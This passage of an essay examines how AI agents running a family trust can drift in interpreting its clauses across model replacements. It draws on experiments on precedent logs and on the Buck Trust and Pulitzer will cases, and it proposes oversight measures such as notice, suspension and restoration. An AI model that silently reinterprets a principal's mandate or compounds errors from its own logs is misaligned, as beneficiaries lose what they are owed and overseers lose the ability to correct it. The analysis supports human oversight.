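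This raised approvals by 39 percentage points in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 in Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 in GPT-6 Luna and 11 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers detected no increase in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With another set of past cases, Sol's decisions shifted slightly away from the recorded ones. An estate that switched from DeepSeek to Opus could therefore keep its log intact but lose most of the log's influence.

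The larger models may only have been following their instructions, which were to apply the written policy. Yao and colleagues did not test the instruction an estate would give, which is to follow past decisions. They tested two instructions to discount past decisions, and the stronger one cut the effect in DeepSeek from 39 to 22 points. Instructions can therefore change how much weight a model gives its log, but may not fully control it.

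The facts of past cases also influenced the models on their own. In one test, the researchers removed the recorded decisions and asked DeepSeek about a guest who wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when the past cases were three much worse stays, including one with no running water, and in all six when they were three weak complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed sideways. The six Claude and GPT models showed the same pattern, with differences of 13 to 41 points. An agent reading a log full of four-year degrees could likewise see a twelve-week coding course as trivial, even if every entry in the log is correct.

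For this reason, adding past cases can make a good model worse. When given correctly decided cases from a searchable store, Opus agreed with human reviewers 20 points less often than it did without cases, and Sol 15 points less often. But Yao and colleagues cite work by Chen and Zhang in which past decisions guided models better than general rules in most of the communities studied. An estate should test its own log with each new model. The trustee can give the model the borderline requests twice, first with the log and then with a copy in which the decisions are reversed, and see how much the answers change.

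In all these tests, people had supplied the past cases, but a log would also contain the agent's own decisions. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one correct past decision made 13 open-weight models more likely to decide a similar later item wrongly. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers stated each item's status.

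### What to write in an entry

| Field | Entry for the 2031 request |
|---|---|
| Facts | Twelve-week coding course, private company, $9,000, no recognised qualification |
| Clause | "Pay for the education of my grandchildren" |
| Decision | Refuse |
| Binding reason | The course leads to no qualification that colleges or employers recognise |
| Incidental remarks | A language school would probably fail for the same reason |
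| Earlier entries | Distinguishes the 2029 payment for a nursing certificate, which the state recognises |
| Model | Name and dated version, settings, fingerprint of the standing prompt |
| Dissent | 4 of 21 runs would have paid, because the course prepares people for work |
| Status | Provisional until the trustee confirms it |

Even if the stated reason isn't how the model reached its answer, the next model can apply that reason and the family can dispute it.

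The dissent helps the trustee identify interpretive drift. Suppose a new model approves the course in 2033 because it prepares people for work. The trustee can see that the 2031 model considered and rejected that argument, so the change probably comes from the model. If the new model instead relies on the state's recognition of the certificate, the trustee can check whether that fact is new.

### A slide in four small steps

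Decisions that follow precedent can still change gradually, because each one can extend the last a little. For example, if the agent pays for any request that matches its most recent payment on at least three of four features, each payment can differ from the previous one on one feature.

| Year | Request | A university runs it | It leads to a qualification | Teaching fills most of the time | Teaching takes most of the money |
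|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | A degree in Spanish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2034 | A semester at a university in Chile, without credit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2038 | A semester at a private language school there | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2041 | Four months in Chile with a class each morning | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2045 | A year of travel in South America, starting with a month of classes | No | No | No | No |

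Each request differs from the previous one in a single feature, so the agent pays for all five, even though the last has nothing in common with the first. Both imaginary models described at the start would have refused to pay for that last trip in full. Each log entry cites the one before it, and a trustee who reviews the entries one at a time may find nothing to object to.

One remedy is to compare each request with the grandmother's own examples instead of the latest payment. If her only example was a degree, the agent would stop in 2038, because the language school matches the degree on just two features. New models can likewise be tested against her own answers instead of their predecessor's. If each model may differ from its predecessor on 5 of her 100 sealed questions, the tenth replacement could differ from her answers on 50, or on about 33 under the earlier formula for random flips.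 If each model is instead allowed ten misses against her own answers, the limit stays at ten after any number of replacements. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly measures how far stored memories drift from an original reference record.

Another remedy limits which differences the agent may use. Yao and colleagues describe a theory of precedent that Horty helped develop, in which a past decision binds only later cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. The 2031 payment would then require the agent to pay for other requests with all four features, but not for the semester without credit. To pay for that semester, the agent would have to justify the payment from the clause and her record.

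A few well-chosen examples would settle more of these cases in advance. Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible combinations. If she approves the degree and refuses the year of travel, she settles only two of them. If she also approves the semester without credit and refuses the private language school, she settles six. Her refusal of the language school covers every request that has no features beyond the school's two, including the four months of morning classes.

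Unfortunately, it also covers the coding course, which is run by a private company, leads to no recognised qualification and consists almost entirely of teaching. She may have refused to pay for the language school because she thought of it as a holiday, but she might still have wanted to pay for a course that leads to a job. Her list left out preparation for work, so the agent can't treat the two courses differently. A short list makes different models more consistent, but it also makes them ignore any difference she forgot to include. The agent should be able to report an unlisted difference to the trustee without acting on it.

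The third remedy is to let a reviewer strike out wrong entries. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents which reuse records of their past work carry errors into later tasks, and that wrong records get in even when people inspect the work. When the researchers added noise to one agent's starting memory, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks. Striking one entry may not be enough, because an agent can also write an error into new memories, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes from reusing it. If a reviewer strikes the entry for the 2038 payment, the entries for the 2041 and 2045 payments still rely on it. Each entry should therefore list the entries it relied on, so that striking one reopens those that relied on it. The struck entry should stay visible with a note, since later models may otherwise repeat the mistake.

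Comparison with her own examples is the best starting point because it works for both requests and models, and doesn't require anyone to judge which differences matter. But she must leave enough examples for it to work. Only a reviewer can correct a mistake that the agent has already made, which raises the question of who should have that power.

### Whether a log entrenches early mistakes

The oldest model makes the first decision on a new kind of request, and it will often be the least capable. If it wrongly refuses the coding course, better models may have to follow the log and repeat the refusal for decades, when one of them might otherwise have corrected it.

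Chance also affects which decisions come first. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study of agents that learn from their own notes. Their results varied widely and depended on the order of their tasks. In the Chilean example, if the year of travel had been the first request, the agent would probably have refused it, and the refusal would have been in the log before the slide began. Two families with identical trusts could end up with different rules because their grandchildren applied in a different order.

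Complaints are more likely to correct a wrong refusal than a wrong payment. A grandchild who is wrongly refused $9,000 has a reason to ask for a review, but one who is wrongly paid does not, and the cost to everyone else may be too small to notice. Reviewers would therefore strike more refusals than payments from the log, and the remaining decisions would increasingly favor payment. To prevent this, the trustee should also review a random sample of payments.

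Early decisions could carry less weight until later ones confirm them. Caputo mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine in some civil-law countries under which past decisions gain authority only after a long series of similar ones. The grandmother could require three decisions before an entry binds anyone. If each decision is right 85% of the time and they are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But a model that sees the first decision may copy it, as DeepSeek tended to, so each model should decide once without the log before consulting it. Using models from different developers would make the decisions more independent, though probably not fully.

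An agent still has good reason to follow an imperfect past decision. The grandmother presumably wanted to treat her grandchildren alike, and a cousin who was refused what another later receives has a fair complaint, even if the second decision was better. Families also need to know before they sign up for a course whether the money is coming. These reasons are strongest when cousins apply within a few years of each other, and much weaker thirty years later.

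The log should therefore have less authority than anything she herself left, because her examples are evidence of what she wanted, while the agent's entries are evidence only of how earlier models read her. She could make confirmed entries binding for fifteen years, long enough for most cousins to get the same treatment, and then have the model in use at that point decide the question again from her examples alone.

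## Review by heirs and courts, and the Buck and Pulitzer cases

Someone must be able to remove a wrong entry from an agent's log or reject a new model. Families and courts hold similar power over human trustees, and the Buck and Pulitzer cases, both American, show how they use it. In both cases, the will stayed the same, but the people carrying it out came to want something different.

### The Buck Trust

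Beryl Buck, a widow with no children, died in Marin County, California, in May 1975. She left the bulk of her estate to care for "the needy in Marin County" and to serve other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, reports that she had signed five wills since 1961, all with the same geographical limit. Her main asset was stock in a small oil company, worth about $11.7 million for tax purposes. Shell bought the stock in 1979 for $253 million.

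The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that made grants in five counties, chose how to spend the Buck Trust's income. Marin, one of the five, was the second-wealthiest county in the country. The foundation's own account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, describes a windfall of roughly $30 million a year and grants in Marin worth three times those in the other four counties combined. The foundation changed its position several times over seven years.

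| Date | The foundation's position |
|---|---|
| July 1979 | A legal memo, written before it accepted the money, calls a petition to lift the limit arguable |
| July 1980 | Its distribution committee agrees to follow the letter of the will until experience shows that this is not feasible |
| January 1983 | Its director, Martin Paley, advises keeping the limit and expects enough good applications for at least five years |
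| June 1983 | The committee leans towards spending up to 10% outside Marin |
| December 1983 | That consensus has gone |
| January 1984 | The committee votes four to two, with one abstention, for change |
| July 1986 | The foundation withdraws its petition and resigns |

*From Dale.*

The foundation sounded steadier in public. In *The squabble for Mrs Buck's bucks*, a 1982 newspaper article, Paley told critics that he was simply carrying out the widow's wishes.

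The foundation's rules let it vary a donor's terms only by a unanimous vote, so it asked a court to apply *cy pres*. This doctrine lets a judge redirect a charitable gift when the donor's purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal and the donor also had a more general charitable aim. The foundation called spending the money in Marin "impracticable" because the fund had grown so large and the neighbouring counties were so much poorer. Nobody seriously argued that spending it there was impossible or illegal.

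Both sides claimed to know what Buck would have wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*, the foundation argued that she would not have limited her gift to affluent Marin if she had known its value. John Simon, a Yale law professor, added that wealthier foundations usually give more broadly, and doubted that she would have wanted to be the exception. John Cook, her lawyer and next-door neighbour since 1938, said that she would have wanted the limit however large the gift was.

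The trial began in February 1986, and the judge soon excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation tried to show that spending in Marin was inefficient by calling witnesses who criticised grants it had made and praised. The foundation gave up after nearly six months. On 15 August the court refused to change the trust and found that Buck had intended the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". Nobody appealed. The lawyers received more than $12 million from the trust.

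The Marin Community Foundation took over in January 1987, and its *Our History* reports that it has since given more than $1 billion from the trust within the county. The court had already ruled by then, so the change of trustee didn't produce the Marin-only reading. Turnover inside the old trustee may have mattered more. Dale reports that the committee's membership changed significantly between the vote to sue and the settlement, and the San Francisco Foundation says that a new committee took over and asked to settle. Dale also lists hostile press coverage, damaging testimony and a weak legal position, so the new members were probably only part of the reason for the settlement.

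The ruling still left room for the reading to change. Dale points out that the will restricted where the money was spent but not who could benefit from it, and the court went on to consider large projects based in Marin that would help people elsewhere. Judge Thompson heard 21 proposals to benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. The article attributes those words to Buck's will, but the clause that Dale quotes doesn't contain them. Within a few years of litigation, a phrase from the dispute was passing as hers. This is a good reason to give every new model the signed text and not only an account of it.

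### The Pulitzer will

Joseph Pulitzer, the owner of the New York *World*, died in 1911. In a codicil (an addition to his will), he put his newspaper shares in trust and denied the trustees any power to sell the shares in the *World*'s company "under any circumstances whatever". He also gave his sons and descendants the duty of "preserving, perfecting and perpetuating" the paper.

By 1931 his three sons were the trustees and received most of the income. The company's three New York newspapers had lost nearly $2 million in 1930, and its reserves could fund them for no more than three months. The sons asked the court for permission to sell. They argued that the ban covered the company's shares but not its newspapers, and that Pulitzer's charge to preserve the *World* guided them as sons, not as trustees.

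The judge, Foley, saw some support for these arguments but preferred a broader one. He held in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* that a court can allow a sale the will forbids in order to save beneficiaries from serious loss. He reasoned that Pulitzer's main purpose must have been to provide a fair income for his children and an intact inheritance for his grandchildren, and that a man of his business ability could not have wanted the papers to continue out of "mere vanity" until the money was gone. Foley also cited an 1893 case in which a court let executors sell shares in the *New York Times* although the owner's will forbade it.

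The court's conclusion was practical, but its account of Pulitzer's main purpose is open to doubt. In the same codicil, Pulitzer wrote that he had run the *World* "from motives higher than mere gain" and had sacrificed his health for it. A reader who gave those words more weight might have told the trustees to keep publishing on a smaller scale for as long as they could.

Foley gave the sons general authority to sell but declined to approve the contract or its price, because a probate court had no power over the company's internal affairs. The company then sold the papers. *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (Foley, 1934) later dealt with the clauses that had depended on the *World*. The editors lost their share of the trust's income, and Pulitzer's children lost a special power to choose who would inherit the shares. A reviewer who overrides one clause of a mandate should therefore look for other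 clauses that depend on it, before a model fills the gaps with its own interpretation.

Foley's opinion attributes the new reading to the losses and mentions no change of trustee.

### How these trustees compare with a new model

The Pulitzer case looks like adaptation, because the same trustees were responding to facts that had changed drastically. The Buck case comes closer to interpretive drift. The foundation knew about the Shell sale and Marin's wealth when it accepted the money, but it decided only four years later that the limit was impracticable. The fund had kept growing, but most of the relevant facts were old. Paley moved from advising against a change to defending one within about a year.

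Even California's attorney general, who was supposed to protect the gift, seems to have changed position. The attorney general had raised the possibility of "charitable saturation" in Marin in 1980, but opposed the petition at trial. Staff maintained that the office had been consistent, but Dale reports that most observers disagreed.

These cases show that keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee a stable reading, but they can't be used to estimate *d*, the chance that a reading flips, for humans. They are famous because people fought over them, and a trustee who quietly becomes stricter about school fees leaves no court ruling.

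The foundation also recognised that it wanted to depart from the will, voted on the matter, and publicly petitioned a court. It never claimed that "Marin County" meant the whole Bay Area. A drifted model would probably not go to court, because it would not detect any departure from the will.

The unanimity rule helped force the question into court. If seven committee members each had an independent 70% chance of favouring a change, a majority would favour it about 87% of the time, but all seven would favour it only about 8% of the time (0.7⁷). An estate could likewise require several different models to agree before the agent departs from a confirmed past decision. The protection would be weaker if the models were related.

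### Who can bring a question to court

Courts don't go looking for changed readings. Someone with standing, meaning a legal right to bring the matter, has to ask.

| Who can ask | Example | Limit when the agent is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Pulitzer's adult heirs supported the sale, and two guardians represented fourteen children | They must know about the trust and notice the change |
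| A trustee or co-trustee | Cook, who helped manage the Buck investments, asked the court to remove the foundation | They need access to the agent's decisions |
| A trust protector or director | The trust document can let one person remove and replace any trustee | They have only the powers the document gives |
| The state attorney general | California's opposed the Buck petition | The office protects charities, not one family's school fees |

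The third row gives the grandmother the most freedom. O'Brien's *Law Firms as Trust Directors* explains that what a director may do depends more on the wording of the trust document than on the director's title. She could therefore name a protector whose only job is to review model changes. For a gift to charity, the attorney general matters more. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, explains that under the common law a donor can't sue to enforce a restricted gift, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

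People outside these groups may have no say, however much they know. In a supplemental ruling in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, the judge turned away James Barrett and Foster Gilroy, who no longer worked for the newspaper company. The trustees had never chosen either man to share in the income, and even the editors they did choose had no right to intervene. Likewise, if an engineer at the operator discovers that an update has made the agent refuse every private course, the engineer would probably have no standing to challenge the change. The trust document could at least require the trustee to record any warning from the engineer and pass it to the protector.

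### What an accounting can reveal

An accounting is a formal statement of what someone managing another person's property received, spent and still holds. A court can examine it and approve or reject it. The court considered the Pulitzer question in a case about settling the trustees' accounts.

In *In re Alice R. Lange* (2025), Gregory Lange asked after his mother's death for the bank statements, receipts and transactions from the time when his sister, Marsha Dixson, had acted for their mother under a power of attorney. A lower court held that he had no standing. A New York appeals court unanimously reversed that decision in October 2025, because the statute lets "any" of several people ask, including a principal's child, and the same people could still ask after the mother's death. Earlier that year, in *Matter of Sawkins*, the same court upheld an order requiring another dead person's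 agent to "file an accounting".

If the grandmother had lived in New York and used an AI agent to pay her bills under a power of attorney held by a nephew, her daughter could demand the nephew's accounts after the grandmother's death. The statute does not list grandchildren, so a grandchild would have to qualify another way, for instance as the grandmother's successor in interest. The ruling covers authority under a power of attorney, which ends at death. For payments the estate agent makes later, the family would rely on their rights under the trust.

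An ordinary accounting also omits refusals, because it lists only money that moved. If a new model begins refusing to pay for coding courses, the accounts just show a larger balance. A grandchild comparing two years of accounts could not tell whether the model had refused applications or no one had applied. The trustee should therefore add every refusal to the accounts, with the clause, the reason and the model version, which the agent's log can supply.

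Regular reports don't help if they leave out the disputed point. From December 1980, a court order required the San Francisco Foundation to report on the Buck Trust every year. It filed five reports, none of which assessed Marin's needs, although the foundation was privately discussing whether the county could use the money.

### Trusts that nobody can enforce

A private trust traditionally needs identifiable beneficiaries. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that this rule was a way to ensure that someone with a legal claim could watch the trustee, not really a theory of human flourishing. Modern law nonetheless allows some trusts with no beneficiary who can sue, including trusts for animals, frozen human remains and other purposes, and Crawford thinks it most likely allows such trusts for maintaining AI companions too.

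Her argument makes it important which clause the agent misreads. If it misreads the education clause, a grandchild loses money and has a reason to complain. But the grandmother might also leave $300,000 to "preserve my letters and photographs" without naming a beneficiary. One model might store the originals in a dry room, and its replacement might scan them and throw the paper away because a digital copy preserves their content. No one has lost a payment, so perhaps no one questions the change. Hu and Long's protocol raises a similar problem, because the money passes to the agent and not to an heir.

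Delaware offers a partial answer in a law signed in August 2025, which defines an "enforcer" for purpose trusts, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). The enforcer owes fiduciary duties unless the trust document says otherwise, and the document can give the enforcer "exclusive standing". Receiving money under such a trust doesn't by itself make someone a beneficiary. A person with a particular interest in the trust's purpose, beyond the general public's, can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer.

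The grandmother could name an archivist as enforcer of her archive clause. But the archivist would gain nothing by keeping watch, and if only the archivist could sue, a grandson who saw the letters in a bin could not. It would be better to pay the archivist for a yearly inspection and let any descendant sue as well. Crawford goes further, proposing stricter duties and more oversight for purpose trusts, with limits on how long they last and how much property they can tie up. A time limit would also leave an enforcer fewer model changes to follow.

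Under the Delaware Code's *Effect of provisions of instrument* (2025), a court can't change the purpose of a charitable or purpose trust unless that purpose has become unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any such purpose. The Buck petition would have had little chance under that rule. But the rule restrains courts, and a retrained or replacement model can interpret "preserve" differently without any court-ordered change.

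### Silent trusts

Some people don't know they are beneficiaries of a trust. ACTEC Foundation's *Silent Trusts* explains that many US states allow a trust's terms to delay notice to beneficiaries, often until they reach a certain age. Settlors worry that young people who expect money will make less effort.

Delaware allows this silence "for a period of time", which can depend on an age, a lifetime, a date or an event that is certain to happen. During that period, a designated representative may go to court for the beneficiary, and their decisions bind the beneficiary unless the document provides otherwise. The statute refers to any representative "then serving", so a badly drafted trust might have no one in that role.

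Suppose the grandmother keeps the education trust secret from each grandchild until the age of 25 and has a representative make requests to the agent. The operator replaces the model every two years. A grandchild who was five when she died would learn about the trust after ten replacements. With the 5% chance of a flip assumed in the first section, the chance that the agent by then takes the opposite view of the coding course is about one in three. The grandchild may also be too old to benefit from a correction.

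Crawford's (2026) *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* argues that silent trusts and enforcement by proxies separate a trustee's power from accountability to the people it affects. Her main example is a trust for embryos, where it may never become clear who the beneficiary is, but the concern also applies to a living grandchild who hasn't heard of the trust. Erskine adds that opening the files may not be enough, because an AI system's reasoning can be opaque even to the fiduciary who deployed it.

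Some secrecy may be reasonable. The grandmother may know that one grandson would drop out of school if he expected an income. She can hide the size of the fund from him and still let an independent representative see every model change and every refusal by the agent.

### Heirs as reviewers

Heirs often know things that no file contains, such as how the grandmother talked about school and what she laughed at. They also gain or lose money depending on the answer. If eight grandchildren will eventually share what is left of the fund equally, a $9,000 coding course for one of them reduces each share by $1,125. The applicant still gains $7,875 overall and so has a strong reason to argue for a broad reading, while each cousin has a weaker reason to resist it.

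A family member's recollection is still evidence, but its value depends on whom it helps. Suppose the trustee thinks it equally likely that the grandmother would have paid or refused. The applicant says she would have paid, as he would 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were not. Hopeful memory could produce the second figure without any lying. His statement raises the chance that she would have paid to only

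0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%.

If he instead admits that she would have refused, the chance that he is right is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86%.

The trustee should give the most weight to relatives who speak against their own interest, and gather recollections soon after the death, before anyone has applied for anything.

The Pulitzer sons show how hard it can be to find a neutral relative. They were trustees and knew their father well, but they also received most of the income and asked for a reading that protected it. The court gave the fourteen children separate guardians because their interests might conflict with those of the adults. But the children also stood to inherit the money that a sale would save. The opinion mentions nobody whose task was to argue for keeping the *World* simply because Pulitzer had ordered it.

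Unrelated institutions can have a stake as well. The Buck Trust made up about two-thirds of the San Francisco Foundation's assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*, and the charities on both sides wanted grants. An estate could have two people who gain from opposite answers review the agent's reading, and act when they agree. When they disagree, it needs a reviewer with no claim on the money. It will eventually need one anyway, since the last relative who knew the grandmother may die decades before the trust ends.

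### Courts as reviewers

A judge usually has no stake in the coding course and can order people to hand over documents and answer questions. But the Buck case took two and a half years from petition to decision, and the fees came to nearly 3% of a fund worth about $450 million. A small trust would lose a much larger share. If a contested hearing cost $30,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would use up 15% of a $200,000 fund, more than three times the price of the course.

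It would not make sense for a grandchild to sue over one refused $9,000 course. If a new model wrongly refuses twelve such courses over the years, the total loss is $108,000, enough to justify a hearing, but no single applicant has lost more than $9,000. Most changes in how a model interprets an ordinary family trust would therefore never reach a judge. A trust protector who sees all twelve refusals can bring one case about the change of model. Morris Nichols reports that in Delaware, people with an interest in a trust can also settle some matters by written agreement without a court.

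Even if a case reaches a judge, the ruling may not settle what the instructions mean. Many trusts leave payments to the trustee's discretion. According to Morris Nichols, if the document doesn't limit that discretion, a Delaware court intervenes only when the fiduciary acted dishonestly or from an improper motive, and doesn't consider whether the decision was reasonable. Such a court might uphold both the 2031 refusal and the 2033 approval. A drift policy like the grandmother's, which forbids changing a decision solely because the model is new, would give the judge a specific rule to enforce.

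Court review also depends on someone continuing to argue the case. When the San Francisco Foundation settled, it received its legal fees and $3 million to help it adjust. The 46 charities that still wanted the limit lifted continued without it and lost. An estate dispute could end the same way if a grandchild gave up before the operator's lawyers did, so the trust should pay a protector's reasonable costs whether or not the protector wins.

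### What a reviewer of an AI agent needs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that before anyone can hold an AI's owners or users to account, they must establish which AI acted. That is harder than it sounds, because a single agent often consists of several running copies based on more than one model. A reviewer of the education clause has to know which of them read it. The grandmother's trust document could require the following:

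1. **Notice.** The operator tells the trustee, the protector and every adult beneficiary about a planned model change at least 30 days ahead, and about an unplanned one within a week of discovering it. The notice names every model involved, the settings, and who chose the replacement and why.
2. **Changed decisions.** The protector receives a list of requests that the old and new models decide differently, in both directions, with repeated runs to separate drift from noise.
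3. **Records.** The protector can read the mandate, the grandmother's own record, the agent's log and all test results, including those that the operator would prefer to leave out.
4. **Suspension.** Any beneficiary can pause new decisions of the disputed kind for fourteen days. Only the protector or a court can extend the pause. Payments already agreed continue.
5. **Restoration.** The protector can return the clause to the previous model, or to the human trustee if that model no longer runs.

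Delaware already requires 30 days' written notice to beneficiaries in some cases when a human trustee resigns. The people of Marin had one day's warning before the San Francisco Foundation filed its petition, which left no time to discuss it. The trustee would still need to test the model regularly to catch unannounced updates.

The third rule addresses another problem from the Buck case. In 1983 the foundation commissioned a study, which found that no level of charitable giving was likely to exhaust a community's needs. The finding weakened the case for spending elsewhere, and the foundation did not disclose the study to the attorney general, who had been pressing for an assessment of needs.

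A cousin could abuse suspension by pausing a payment to hurt a rival or to keep more money in the fund. The fourteen-day maximum limits the harm, and the document could also allow each beneficiary only one pause per model change. Restoration also corrects wrongful refusals better than wrongful payments. If a grandchild is wrongly refused, the trustee can still pay late, though perhaps after the course has begun. The trustee can seldom recover fees from a school that has already taught the course, so a large first payment to a new kind of school should wait until the protector has seen it.

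The protector will need successors too. O'Brien recommends law firms for this kind of role because they often know the client and can pass the work from one lawyer to the next, and openly acknowledges that the fees add to the firms' profits. Each new lawyer may read "education" differently from the last, as successive members of the Buck committee differed over Marin. The trust should therefore hold each new protector to the same standard as the models, by asking them to answer the grandmother's sealed questions before taking office.
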